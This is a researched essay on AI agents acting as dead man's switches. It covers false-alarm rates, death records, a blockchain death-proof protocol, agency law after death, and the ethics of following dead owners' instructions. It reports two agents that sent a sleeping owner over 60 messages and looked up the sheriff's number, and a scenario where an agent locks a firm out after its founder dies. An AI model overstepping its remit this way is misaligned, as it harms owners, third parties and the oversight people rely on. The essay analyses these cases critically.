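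If the agent needs one designated person to confirm the death, and that person has died or moved without leaving an address, the agent waits forever. Naming two or three people, any one of whom can confirm, makes a permanent wait less likely, but it also means more people could confirm wrongly.

### When one cause silences everyone

The contacts improved the odds by a factor of 20 only because the example assumed that whatever kept Ben from replying didn't also stop them. A flood or a long power cut can keep both Ben and his contacts from replying.

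Suppose an event that cuts off both Ben and his contacts for 60 days happens once in a thousand years. Among the 10,000 owners, such events add ten false alarms a year that the contacts can't catch, on top of the five that already got through. The chance that a silent owner is dead falls from 80% to 57%. If the event happens once in 200 years, the chance falls to 26%.

The same ten alarms would barely affect the seven-day timer, which already lets 250 through. Shared causes worsen the results most for the settings that look safest. A disaster also kills people, so the true figures would be a little better than these, but the 80% is still a best case.

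Most shared causes are more ordinary than a flood. Ben might go sailing with his only contact, the agent might lose its connection, or the laptop might sit switched off in a cupboard for two months.

Contacts who live in different places and use different channels help with the first kind of problem. For the others, the agent needs to confirm that it could have heard from Ben before it counts his silence. A friend could send it a test message each week, and the agent would pause the timer whenever the message failed to arrive.

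### Two agents and a sleeping owner

Without any such calculation, the two OpenClaw agents sent over 60 messages to their sleeping owner. The account still depends on an unverified post the owner made on 2 October 2026 under the name Grok's Therapist.

According to the post, which NDTV quotes in full, the two agents had found each other and called each other "sibling". At about 11 pm, one asked the other whether it had heard from the owner. The other had not, and the six-hour search began.

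According to Heute's *KI-Agenten sorgten sich um schlafenden User*, the owner had told the agents about being ill so that they would expect less use over the next few days. One agent, thinking the owner might be asleep, asked for an emoji as soon as the owner saw its message. The agents also looked up the sheriff's office number but couldn't call it or fill in the emergency services' contact forms. The Tribune adds that they found emergency contact details on the laptop. Neither newspaper reports that the agents wrote to any of those contacts, who might have been able to check on the owner.

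People go silent every night when they sleep. For somebody with Ben's risk of death, the chance of dying on a given night is about one in 180,000. If illness made that a hundred times higher, it would still be about one in 1,800. Ben's illness was evidence that he had died, but six hours without a message starting at 11 pm added almost none.

The second agent had the same laptop, chat apps and sleeping owner as the first, so it was bound to have heard nothing either, and its answer added no information. After a few hours of searching, both agents agreed that something was wrong, although neither had learned anything the other didn't know.

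The formula gives a less obvious result for what they did. A message to a sleeping person does almost no harm, so a tiny probability justifies the first one, though hardly the sixtieth. Calling the police is harder to judge. Here *p* has to be the chance that the owner is alive and needs help, because an ambulance can't help someone who has died. If that chance were also one in 1,800, the call would be justified only if a rescue was worth about 1,800 wasted visits. It may well be worth that to the person rescued, but no sheriff's office could answer such calls from every agent whose owner was asleep.

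### What an official death record adds

An agent could wait for an official record of the death instead of inferring it from silence. Such records are much better evidence, though they are sometimes wrong.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) posted 5.6 million deaths to its records in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them (0.22%) were incorrect, according to an audit by its inspector general, *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (SSA OIG, 2026). The odds that a record is right are thus about 450 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the best setting in Ben's table. A death record would meet even the 95% threshold for company files.

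The real error rate is probably somewhat higher than 0.22%, which counts only the mistakes SSA has found. That figure is also an average over all ages. A clerk's typing error can mark a person of any age as dead, but most real deaths occur among the old, so a death record for a 29-year-old is a little more likely to be wrong than the average suggests.

The audit gives two causes, mistyped numbers and false reports from sources such as relatives, other government agencies and banks. An agent could cause a false report if it triggers by mistake and tells Ben's bank that he has died, since the bank may then report the death to SSA. The resulting record would seem to confirm the agent's guess, but it would not be independent evidence, because the agent helped to create it.

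The audit identified 24,219 beneficiaries who had at least one incorrect death record between 2020 and 2024. In a random sample of 175 of them, SSA staff had corrected 78 records without properly documenting why the death had been recorded or why they had removed it. As a result, neither the agency nor someone designing a switch can tell from its records which kinds of death report go wrong most often.

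In an earlier report, the Social Security Advisory Board put the number of living people recorded as dead at about 8,000 a year. The consequences it lists, closed bank accounts and refusals of credit or employment, resemble those of a false trigger. The Social Security Administration gives these people a letter to show to creditors and others, so they have to sort out the problem with each institution separately.

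Death records can also be missing. From November 2018 to October 2022, the states sent SSA about 13.7 million death reports, and its system rejected nearly 1.5 million (11%), mostly because they failed its verification checks, according to an earlier SSA OIG report. Some of those deaths may have entered the records another way. But checks meant to keep living people out of the death records also exclude some real deaths, so a switch that depends on a record might never trigger.

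A personal agent probably can't consult the Social Security Administration's death records, because the agency shares them only with government agencies and certified users such as banks. A relative would have to send the agent a death certificate. The agent could then message Ben once more and wait, because he could still answer if a clerk had recorded him as dead by mistake.

### A procedure for proving death

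*Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design by Botao Amber Hu and Iris Long, combines most of these kinds of evidence in one procedure. They wrote it in the form of a technical standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Visitors to their website can draft a will for an afterlife agent and watch a simulation of it, but the site never activates an agent, so nobody has tested the procedure on a real death.

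Anyone can start the procedure by claiming that the owner has died and posting a *bond*, a deposit they lose if the claim proves false. The owner's will names witnesses that then add evidence, which can be official registries, a group of people who must agree, or a dead man's switch. The owner sets the weight of each kind of evidence, and silence counts for more the longer it lasts.

A *challenge window* follows, in which others can dispute the claim. The window is longer when the evidence is weaker. The design doesn't specify lengths, but Ben might allow a week if a registry and two friends all report his death, and a year if the only evidence is that he has stopped checking in.

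While the claim is pending, any authenticated sign of life from Ben cancels it, and the claimant loses the bond. If Ben is incapacitated, his appointed guardians can suspend the proceedings. Ben also chooses what counts as death, since the medical, legal and social definitions differ.

The veto fits the threshold formula. If the owner is alive, an agent that takes over their money and acts without human control does enormous harm, so *C* is far larger than *B*, and almost no amount of testimony should outweigh a message from the owner. According to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, "liveness is self-evidencing, death is only ever hearsay", meaning that Ben can prove he is alive with one signature, but witnesses can never quite prove he is dead, however many there are.

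But the signature proves only that somebody has Ben's key. A thief can use it to make Ben appear alive for years after his death, and if Ben loses it, he can't veto anything even while he is alive.

The bond has a similar gap, because it deters false claims only if Ben is likely to veto them. Suppose a claimant would gain *G* from a successful claim and lose a bond *D* if Ben vetoes it. The claimant comes out ahead on average when (1 − *v*)*G* is greater than *vD*, where *v* is the chance of a veto. If Ben is at home, *v* is close to 1 and a false claimant would probably lose the bond. If he is in a coma, *v* is close to zero and hardly any bond would deter a dishonest claimant, so stopping a false claim depends on the witnesses and on whether a guardian steps in.

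Hu and Long concede several of these problems: money payable on death amounts to a bounty on the owner's life, their design can flag a coerced check-in but not prevent it, and an owner who vanishes for long enough will be declared dead while alive. The last error is hard to undo because once a claim is final, nobody can change the will and the agent holds the money. An owner who came back after three years in a foreign prison would apparently have to use whatever termination procedure they had chosen before leaving.

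A simpler proposal for inheriting digital tokens, published on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, gives the veto to the executors, any of whom can cancel the announcement of a death. If they disagree, a court can settle the matter before the process starts again. This protects an owner who is in a coma or has lost the key. It also lets one executor delay a genuine inheritance until the others go to court, but for most families that would still be better than paying out the estate of someone who is alive.

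## Checking who has authority to act after a death

Even if Ben's switch triggers only after he has died, his agent still needs legal authority to move his money or close his accounts. In the United States, an agent's authority generally ends when the person it acts for dies. Courts developed that rule for brokers, lawyers and relatives, so it fits software awkwardly, but anyone disputing what Ben's agent did would probably begin with that rule.

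### What a death does to an agent's authority

American courts often follow the Restatement of Agency, which summarizes case law and is not a statute. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains its main sections. *Actual authority* is the power an agent has because the principal has shown that they want the agent to act. Under section 2.01, the agent must reasonably believe at the time of acting that the principal wants the act done. An instruction Ben wrote in 2026 therefore gives his agent authority in 2030 only if the agent still reasonably believes then that he wants it carried out.

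Under Section 3.07, the death of an individual principal ends the agent's actual authority, but only once the agent has *notice* of the death. Similarly, the termination takes effect against someone who deals with the agent, such as a supplier, only once that person has notice.

Notice is broader than knowledge. Under the Restatement's definition, an agent has notice of a fact if it knows the fact, has reason to know it, has received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty to someone else. A human assistant who has received an email from Ben's sister headed "Funeral on Friday" probably has notice even without opening it.

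If the principal becomes incapacitated, an agent loses authority under section 3.08 only when it has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. The principal can also sign a durable power of attorney, which gives an agent authority from the moment of incapacity or keeps existing authority in force despite it. Section 3.07 has no such option for death, so Ben can appoint someone to run his affairs while he is in a coma, but that person's authority will end when he dies. An owner's single set of instructions for "if I go silent" therefore covers both incapacity and death, which have different rules.

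An agent can also have *apparent authority*, which depends on what other people reasonably believe. Suppose Ben's agent has ordered stock from the same supplier every month for two years, and Ben has always paid. It orders again a week after his death, even though his sister has told it that he died. Its actual authority has ended, but the supplier hasn't heard about the death, and Ben's own conduct gives it good reason to think the agent can still order for him. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts until that belief stops being reasonable, so Ben's estate may have to pay for the stock. The rule protects the supplier but doesn't permit the agent to order, because an agent must still act within its actual authority.

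### Acts done before the news arrives

An older rule was much harsher on people who didn't know about the death. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, decided by New York's highest court in 1889, Paul Weber had given Hartwig a power of attorney. Weber died abroad in January 1874. That May, Bridgman, who didn't know Weber was dead, paid Hartwig about $2,071 to clear a mortgage that Weber owned. The court found no sign that Hartwig had passed the money on to Weber's widow.

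She sued on the mortgage years later and won. Hartwig's authority had ended at the moment of death, so Bridgman's payment did not bind the estate. Hartwig had known of the death, but the court stated the rule broadly enough to apply whether or not anyone knew. Anyone who dealt with an agent took the risk that the principal had died. Under that rule, everything a dead man's switch did for its owner after the owner's death would be void unless an exception applied.

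Many legislatures have since moved the risk to the estate. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, the principal's death does not end a durable power of attorney for anyone who acts under it in good faith and without actual knowledge of the death, and their actions bind the people who inherit. The Massachusetts General Court's *Power of attorney not revoked until notice* extends the same protection to any written power, durable or not.

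Under section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many states have adopted, a power of attorney terminates when the principal dies. Justia's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2021) shows this rule in Utah's version. Under the same section, in the current text from the Utah Legislature, termination has no effect on an agent or anyone else who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of it.

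"Actual knowledge" requires more than notice. An agent that puts the chance of Ben's death at 80% doesn't know that he is dead, but a court might well say that it had reason to know. Under the Restatement, its authority would then end, but the statutes would still protect what it did.

It is doubtful, though, that the statutes would help a switch. They apply to a power of attorney, which in the uniform act is a record giving authority to a *person*, and they require the agent to act in good faith. They suit a daughter who pays her father's electricity bill without knowing that he died an hour earlier in another city. It would be harder to argue that an AI agent that had waited months to act on its owner's death didn't know about it.

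Under a Florida law dating from 1945 and still in place in 2009, a report that the principal was missing in a war involving the United States did not count as notice of death (Florida Senate, *Power of attorney; authority of nominee when principal dead*, 2009). An expired timer is weaker evidence of death than a military report, so by the same reasoning it shouldn't count as notice either. The law also let a human agent swear that they had not known of the death, which settled the point unless there was fraud, but a program can't swear to anything.

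### The bank's ten days

Under section 4-405 of the Uniform Commercial Code, in the version given in the West Virginia Legislature's *Death or incompetence of customer*, a bank that knows its customer is dead may still pay cheques for ten days after the date of death, but only those the customer drew on or before that date. Anyone who claims an interest in the account can order the bank to stop. People who plan for a death sometimes hear a broader version of this rule, that the bank will go on paying for ten days.

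Suppose Ben dies on 5 October. His landlord deposits a cheque on 12 October that Ben wrote on the 2nd, and the bank may pay it. On 9 October the switch triggers and Ben's agent orders a transfer to his daughter. The ten-day rule doesn't cover this transfer, because it isn't a cheque and Ben didn't issue it while he was alive. The rule is meant to spare people with a recent cheque from having to claim against the estate, not to allow new payments after the death.

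The bank's authority to pay and collect cheques continues after a customer's death until it learns of the death and has had a reasonable chance to act on it. This protects the bank from claims that it should have stopped. But it doesn't legitimize a payment that someone else ordered after the death, and the estate may still be able to recover the money from the recipient.

### The notice dilemma

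These rules create a dilemma for anyone who sets up an acting switch. The agent has no ground for following an instruction that Ben meant for after his death until it has good evidence that he is dead, but that evidence also gives it notice, which ends the authority it had until then.

The dilemma affects only some of the items on Ben's list. Actual authority concerns acts that have legal consequences for the principal, such as closing accounts, moving money and ending contracts. Delivering a farewell letter usually has no legal consequences, so nobody needs to be Ben's legal agent to do it.

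Even for those acts, the dilemma has a gap. Let *a* be the probability of death at which Ben's instruction tells the agent to act, and *n* the probability at which a court would find that the agent had notice. If the agent estimates the probability at *p*, it has both an instruction and the authority to follow it when

*a* ≤ *p* < *n*.

No court puts a number on *n*, so the 75% used here is a guess. Ben wants the agent to suspend his monthly stock order if he may be dead. A wrong suspension would take him one phone call to fix, so he sets *a* at 5%. The seven-day timer with contacts gives a *p* of about 7%, which is above *a* and well below *n*, so the agent can suspend the order while it still has authority. The threshold for the company files was about 95%, so by the time the agent is sure enough to act on them, *p* has passed *n* and its authority has ended.

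The agent can therefore use this gap mainly for acts that do little harm if the owner turns out to be alive, which is sensible. But Ben has to word the instruction to fit, for example as "suspend the order if I might be dead." The instruction "suspend the order when I die" would leave the agent waiting for his death, which ends its authority.

A more ambitious reply is to leave death out of the instruction. Ben could write, "If I haven't checked in for seven days, close these accounts." The agent can establish that he has been silent for seven days without knowing why. If he is alive, he has authorized the closure, and if he is dead but the agent has no notice of his death, its authority continues under section 3.07.

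This is probably the best legal argument for an acting switch, and it works for a plain timer that runs without checking with anyone. But Ben then has to accept that the agent will close his accounts if the timer runs out while he is on a hiking trip. He can't say he only meant it for his death, because that would make his death a condition again.

The argument also gives Ben a reason not to have the agent ask his contacts whether he has died, even though asking them cut his false alarms by a factor of 20. If his sister answers "He died on Thursday", the agent has notice and should stop. An agent that asks nobody would be in a stronger legal position, though perhaps not for long. Notice includes what the agent has reason to know, and an agent that reads Ben's inbox will soon find the condolences.

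Delayed actions have the same problem. If a farewell letter goes out at once and an account closure waits a week, people will reply to the letter before the account is closed, and one of them may well report the death. The agent could then have had authority for the first action but not the last. Under a separate rule, which matters most for old instructions, the agent would also lose authority if it should realize that Ben would no longer want the action taken.

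### Powers that survive because someone else relies on them

The Restatement's one real exception for death is the *power given as security*, which exists to protect somebody other than the person who created it. Under section 3.12, it secures a title or the performance of a duty, and its creator gives it when the duty arises or in return for something of value. Under section 3.13, the power survives its creator's death if the duty does too, unless the parties agreed otherwise.

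Say Ben borrows $10,000 from a friend and gives her the power to take coins from a particular wallet if he doesn't repay. If he dies owing the money, both the debt and her power survive. She could use software to watch for the missed payment and move the coins. The software would be working for her, a living person with her own claim.

Most instructions that people put in a dead man's switch don't qualify. A gift to Ben's daughter doesn't secure a duty, and neither does an order to publish files. The best candidate in Afterself is the token pool, which would transfer Ben's tokens to strangers. Its members could argue that each of them promised tokens in exchange for a share of everyone else's, and that Ben's promise was meant to outlast him. The argument may still fail, because none of the skill's commands pays the survivors.

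### Whether software can be an agent in law

The discussion so far has treated Ben's agent like a human one, and most lawyers would object to that. In *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, Kleinberger (2011) wrote that a computer program cannot be an agent and called the statutory term "electronic agent" oxymoronic. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) reports an apparent consensus on the point. He quotes a comment in the Restatement that describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", but notes that it begins "At present", which leaves room for a different rule later. He also cites scholars who think that a computer used like a human agent should be treated like one, and suggests that the case for applying agency law may grow stronger as software becomes more autonomous. His own article uses agency law only to analyse the problems.

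Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also apply agency law only by analogy. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and software can't. Liability restrains human agents because they fear losing money, but a program has no such fear. They treat agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent by other means, such as limiting what a website's interface will accept from the AI agent.

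Desai and Riedl's analogy is of little help with a switch that acts after a death. According to the Restatement comment they quote, the principal's right of control presupposes that the principal can assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. Ben can do none of these once he is dead. Desai and Riedl also criticize Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties who deal with an agent. That criticism is stronger after a death, because only the third parties can still be harmed.

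If the agent is only a tool, it never had any authority that Ben's death could end, so what matters is whose act it performs. The main American rules are in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it, and so has the District of Columbia.

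UETA and the federal E-SIGN Act define an electronic agent in almost the same words. Under UETA's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. In 1999 the drafters foresaw programs that might learn from experience and write their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition in light of those abilities. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, the state's version of UETA section 14, allows two electronic agents to form a contract with each other even when no human knew of the terms.

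This would settle the matter if Ben were alive, but much of what a dead man's switch does falls outside UETA. The act covers only transactions, meaning dealings between two or more people in business, commerce or government. It excludes wills, one-sided acts and the parts of the Uniform Commercial Code that govern payment systems. A purchase from a supplier fits the act well, but a letter to Ben's sister or a post on Facebook is not a transaction, and a bank transfer comes under other rules.

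The definition and the rules on automated contracts also don't deal with a user who has died. Under ordinary contract law, an offer lapses when the person who made it dies, so a program that makes new offers in Ben's name may be making them for nobody. But most contracts he signed while alive bind his estate, and an automatic renewal might count as part of one. UETA's definition of "person" also includes an estate, so if Ben's executor finds the agent and decides to keep it running, the estate becomes its user, and a living human is responsible for that decision.

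*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, concludes that the only plausible agent in law is the company that provides the service, which would have to take full responsibility for what the software does. An AI system can't be the agent because it can't hold property or make agreements, and it can't be a subagent because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal.

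That could work for a hosted service with a signed contract. The company would be an ordinary legal agent and would have to stop once it had notice of Ben's death. It works poorly for Afterself because none of the suppliers agreed to represent Ben. He runs OpenClaw on his own laptop, takes the instructions from a public directory and pays another company for the model.

### Wills, trusts and other routes that survive

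Ben can get most of what he wants by giving the authority to living people. A will names an *executor*, or personal representative, who has the legal power to administer the dead person's estate. That power comes from the will and a court's appointment, so it begins around the time an agent's authority ends. The executor may use software, including Ben's old agent, but the executor is then its principal and can read, change or discard the plans.

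Ben's encrypted vault is almost certainly not a will. Most states require a signature and two witnesses, though some accept handwritten wills without witnesses and some have special rules for electronic wills. An action plan that reads "send my coins to my daughter" shows what he wanted but probably gives her nothing. If the agent sends the coins anyway, the estate might claim them back from her. Ben should leave them to her in the will and keep the wallet's seed phrase somewhere else, because a will generally becomes public once someone files it with the court.

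The drawback is that a court may take weeks to appoint an executor, and people hope a switch will act during that time. The Uniform Probate Code, which a minority of states have adopted, helps a little. Before the appointment, it lets the person named as executor in the will carry out written instructions about the body and the funeral. It also lets an executor approve what other people did for the estate earlier, if an executor could properly have done the same. Somebody who paid Ben's staff in the first week might get that approval. But the New York court refused to treat Weber's widow as having approved a payment she knew nothing about.

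A trust avoids most of the delay. Ben transfers property to a trustee, who legally owns it and must use it for the people Ben names. Ben can be the trustee himself while he is well and name a successor to take over when he dies. The successor isn't his agent, so Ben's death does not end the successor's authority. The trust document can also make silence a condition, for example by letting the successor step in if nobody has been able to reach Ben for 60 days. A living trustee would then judge whether he is really missing. But a trust controls only the property Ben has put into it, and people often sign the document and forget to move their accounts.

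Ben can fill in a form that names a beneficiary for a bank account, retirement fund or life insurance policy. The institution pays that person when it receives proof of death. The payment doesn't go through the will, and the form usually overrides the will for that asset, so the money can go to a former partner if the form is out of date.

Most states have a separate statute for online accounts, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. It gives priority to choices the user made in an *online tool*. This is a setting, such as Google's Inactive Account Manager, where the company that holds the account lets the user choose who may see its contents. If the user can change the setting at any time, it overrides a contrary instruction in a will. If the user has set nothing, instructions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record apply. If there are none, the company's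 terms of service apply.

Afterself isn't an online tool in this sense, because an online tool has to be provided by the company that holds the account. A note in the vault might still count as a "record" in which Ben allows his executor to read his email, but a signed paper would be less open to dispute. The act gives people access to accounts but does not authorize them to transfer money, and it forbids them to use that access to impersonate the user. An executor who left ghost mode answering messages from Ben's account without the optional label would risk breaking that rule.

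| What Ben wants | Who can do it lawfully | What he has to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| A farewell letter delivered | Anyone he trusts, or a program | The finished letter |
| Funeral wishes followed | The executor named in his will, in some states before appointment | Written instructions that the executor already has |
| Coins left to his daughter | The executor or a trustee | A will or trust, and separate access to the wallet |
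| Savings paid out quickly | The bank | A beneficiary form |
| Email and photos shared | The account provider | The provider's online tool |
| A business kept running | A trustee, or another officer of the company | A trust, or a second person with authority |

In most of these rows, a program can still help by telling the right person that Ben has stopped responding and where the documents are. It can do this without any authority to act for Ben after his death.

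### German and French mandates that survive death

German law differs from the American rule. Under section 672 of the German Civil Code, a mandate does not end with the principal's death if there is any doubt about what the parties intended. Under section 168, a power of attorney lasts as long as the legal relationship it is based on. A German can therefore give a friend a power that continues after death or begins at death, and banks there commonly deal with such powers.

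This removes most of the notice dilemma, because the friend may keep acting after learning of the death. But the friend now acts for the heirs, who can generally revoke the power. This gives living people the control that the dead principal has lost. A switch built on the same idea would need to accept a stop order from the heirs, but many switches accept commands only from their owner.

In France, an ordinary mandate ends at death, but a special one, the *mandat à effet posthume*, takes effect then. Under article 812 of the Code civil, a person can appoint one or more people or companies to manage all or part of their estate on behalf of identified heirs. Under the articles that follow, the principal must have a serious and legitimate reason, connected with the heirs or the property, and must state it precisely. A notary must draw up the document, and the appointee must accept before the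 principal dies. The mandate normally lasts up to two years, or five if an heir is too young or unfit to manage the property or if the estate includes business assets. A judge can extend it.

If Alice had lived in France, she could have used this to appoint a manager for her shares for five years, stating her fear for the company as the reason. The manager would have known about the appointment and agreed to it. She could not have appointed her cloud agent, because it is neither a person nor a company. Both countries let authority continue after a death, but they give it to someone the heirs can find and take to court.

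### Who can be sued for the loss

The campaign that wrote the Alice scenario is right that she can't be liable for what her agent did, but her estate can be. In most states, people can sue an estate for wrongs the dead person committed, and the customers who lost critical services could argue that Alice was careless when she set up the switch. The comment in UETA that a tool's user answers for its results would support their case, at least by analogy.

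Anyone harmed would have to act quickly, because claims against an estate usually face short deadlines, often of months, and the executor then distributes what is left. A switch with a long timer may not trigger until the money is gone. The law may also not clearly cover some of the harm, because Alice was careless while she was alive and nobody was hurt until after her death.

Her company may be easier to sue. If the agent was working for the company, Alice was never its principal, so her death did not end its authority under the rule for individuals. The company still exists, and its customers have contracts with it. It also can't easily shift the blame to its software. Desai and Riedl describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal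 rejected the argument. Alice's company could then try to recover its losses from her estate by arguing that a founder has no right to lock out her own firm. An American court has convicted a programmer, Davis Lu, for hiding code that did much the same to his employer.

Living people who help the switch operate can also be liable. A trusted contact who falsely reports Ben absent to get at his tokens has probably committed fraud. An executor who knows about the switch and leaves it running may have to compensate the estate for its losses, because executors must protect the estate. A human agent who signs a contract without authority is normally liable to the other party for claiming to have it. If the agent is software, the other party loses that claim because a program has no assets to pay it with.

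The companies that supply the agent or the model will point to their terms of service, which often cap their liability and require arbitration, as *Agents Aren't Agents* notes. Those terms bind Ben and perhaps his estate, but not a stranger whose medical details his agent published, because the stranger never accepted them. The stranger would still have to show that the product was defective or the company was careless, and the company will answer that the agent did what its owner told it to. Volunteers who write an open-source skill are harder to sue and less likely to have insurance.

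As a last resort, an estate can often recover a payment that nobody had authority to make from whoever received it, provided that the recipient is identifiable and hasn't spent the money. A bank transfer records the recipient's name, but a cryptocurrency transfer may leave only an address, in which case the heirs bear the loss. Under the API Liability campaign's signature rule, an injured party would at least have a living person to sue.

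## Deciding which earlier instructions should still be followed

An executor has authority over Ben's property, but both the executor and any program that reads Ben's instructions still have to work out which ones to carry out. WAKE starts from the principle that the owner's wishes prevail, but that is little help when the latest record of those wishes is six years old.

### How an instruction fails after a death

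Suppose Ben writes three instructions in October 2026 and dies in 2032.

An instruction that was sensible when it was written may stop being sensible when the facts change. Suppose that in 2026 Ben tells his AI agent to send Dan, who manages his shop, the login for the supplier account after Ben's death. In 2029 Dan leaves, opens a rival shop and sues Ben.

Suppose Ben tells his AI agent to "turn on ghost mode." A year later he tells his sister over dinner that he finds the idea creepy and means to switch it off. He never gets round to it, so the instruction is still in his file.

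Ben tells his agent, "Send Mom's letters to my sister." He means the letters their mother wrote, which he has scanned into a folder. The agent finds his unsent farewell letter to their mother and sends his sister that instead. Ben still wanted what he asked for, but the agent misread it.

An agent that reads Ben's inbox could find out about the lawsuit. Only his sister remembers the remark at dinner, so a better model couldn't find out about it either. A better model would misread fewer sentences, but when it did misread one, it would have no sign that anything was wrong, while Ben's sister would know as soon as she saw who the letter was addressed to.

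### Why anyone should obey the dead

Ben's heirs may ask why they should follow any of this. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people have interests in things they will never witness. For example, slander in a distant town damages a person's reputation even if they never hear of it. Feinberg saw no reason why this would be different if the person had already died.

It is unclear who suffers the harm, since the dead person no longer exists. According to *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), Pitcher argued in 1984 that the harm falls on the person as they were when alive. Suppose Ben spends years on a novel and his sister burns it after his funeral. On this view, the victim is Ben while he was writing, because his work was going to come to nothing. Pitcher denied that this requires the future to change the past. He argued that if the world blew up during the next presidency,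 it would already be true that today's president is the second-to-last.

The essay on Pitcher objects that this means the future is fixed in advance. It would also mean that no life is ever finished. Ben's life gets worse with the burning, better when a copy turns up 200 years later, and worse again when everyone forgets him.

Ernest Partridge denied that the dead can be harmed. "After death no events can alter a moment of a person's life", he wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002). On his view, an interest exists only while somebody has it, so Ben's interests end when he dies. Joan Callahan also denied that the dead can be harmed, and traced most of the duties people seem to owe them to duties they owe the living.

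Derek Parfit gave a partial reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that distinguishes desires that are conditional on the person continuing to have them from desires that aren't. Ben wants a monthly box of coffee only for as long as he wants coffee, but he wants his daughter to finish school whether or not he is alive to want it.

Partridge still thought that people should keep their promises to the dead. Survivors who break a promise because the dead are beyond harm give everyone else less reason to trust such promises. Alfred Nobel would hardly have left his fortune for prizes if executors in his day had usually kept the money. The essay on Pitcher also distinguishes wronging someone from harming them. People can wrong the dead without affecting them, just as they can remember the dead without affecting them, but harming someone is more like kicking them, which requires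 that the person still exist.

The burden of following a dead person's instructions falls on the living. Ott, in *Are There Duties To The Dead*, imagines a Mrs White who devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat. Her son wonders whether he must keep it going, and Ott asks to whom he could owe that duty, now that she no longer exists. Lam, in *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, points out that people already disregard many such wishes. A widow may remarry even if she promised her dying husband that she wouldn't, and companies don't treat a dead founder's wishes for the business as binding.

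Neither side of this dispute supports following a file of instructions exactly as written. Partridge defends a custom that people want while they are alive, and few of them would want an agent to send a login to someone who is suing them. Obedience also has greater drawbacks when an agent is the one obeying. Mrs White's son can sell the laundromat when he tires of it, but an agent whose server is paid for would keep it open.

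### Dworkin and Dresser on earlier choices

The nearest developed argument is about advance directives, in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture again and again, enjoyed her peanut butter sandwiches and seemed very happy. He supposed that before she became ill, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. The question is whether her doctors should let her die if she then caught pneumonia.

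Dworkin thought Margo's directive should be respected. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life as a whole has gone in a way they think worthwhile. Margo could no longer judge her critical interests, but she had done so while she still could. In his view, overruling her would put a few pleasant years ahead of her own judgment of what made her life worthwhile.

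Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes and have no such overall plan. They may also sign a directive knowing little about dementia, which may turn out less terrible than they feared. Competent patients can change their minds when they learn more, but a binding directive takes that chance away from Margo. Dresser argues that the doctors' patient is the contented woman in front of them, and that her present good can outweigh an old document.

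The comparison fails here because Ben has no present experience that his agent could make worse by following an old instruction. That seems to support Dworkin's view, at least for anyone who thinks the dead have interests. Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, argues that people can harm the dead and uses this claim to clarify directives for dementia.

Dresser's other objections still apply. In 2026 Ben doesn't know what 2032 will be like, and once he is dead he can't revise his instructions. Dresser's concern for Margo's experience applies here to the people Ben leaves behind. His sister has to read the messages from ghost mode, and his staff have to work in a shop whose supplier account a rival controls.

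A directive usually leads doctors to withhold treatment, and a doctor who finds it unclear can phone the family. A switch triggers a program to act, possibly without anyone checking the instructions, so it may lack this safeguard.

Dworkin's distinction still helps sort Ben's file. A request to publish his novel expresses what he thought his life was for, so it deserves weight even after many years. The login was only a means of keeping the shop stocked, and once Dan is a competitor, it no longer does that.

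### Instructions as incomplete contracts

People have long had to work with instructions that don't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers give an AI system with contracts. Almost nobody can write a complete contract, one that covers every possible situation, because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas to be delivered next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

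Some gaps are deliberate. The parties may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or to let a third party decide.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also mentions only the boxes walks around the vase, because she knows that her employer or a court would hold her responsible for breaking it, or that she would feel guilty. A fixed rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough, because nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want software that can work out what the people around it would condemn, as the mover does.

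In their account, law, custom and other outside institutions fill most of the gaps. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* gives the principal's continued supervision a larger role in filling them. While Ben is alive, he can notice that his agent has gone wrong and correct it, but those corrections stop when he dies.

The agent can still use custom as a guide after Ben dies. From custom, it could work out that it shouldn't announce his death on Facebook before his family has heard, but not whether he had forgiven Dan. Any gap Ben meant to deal with later becomes permanent unless he named somebody to fill it. People get used to giving their agents short instructions because they can step in when something goes wrong, and they may write their last instructions the same way.

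### When the agent should conclude that Ben would object

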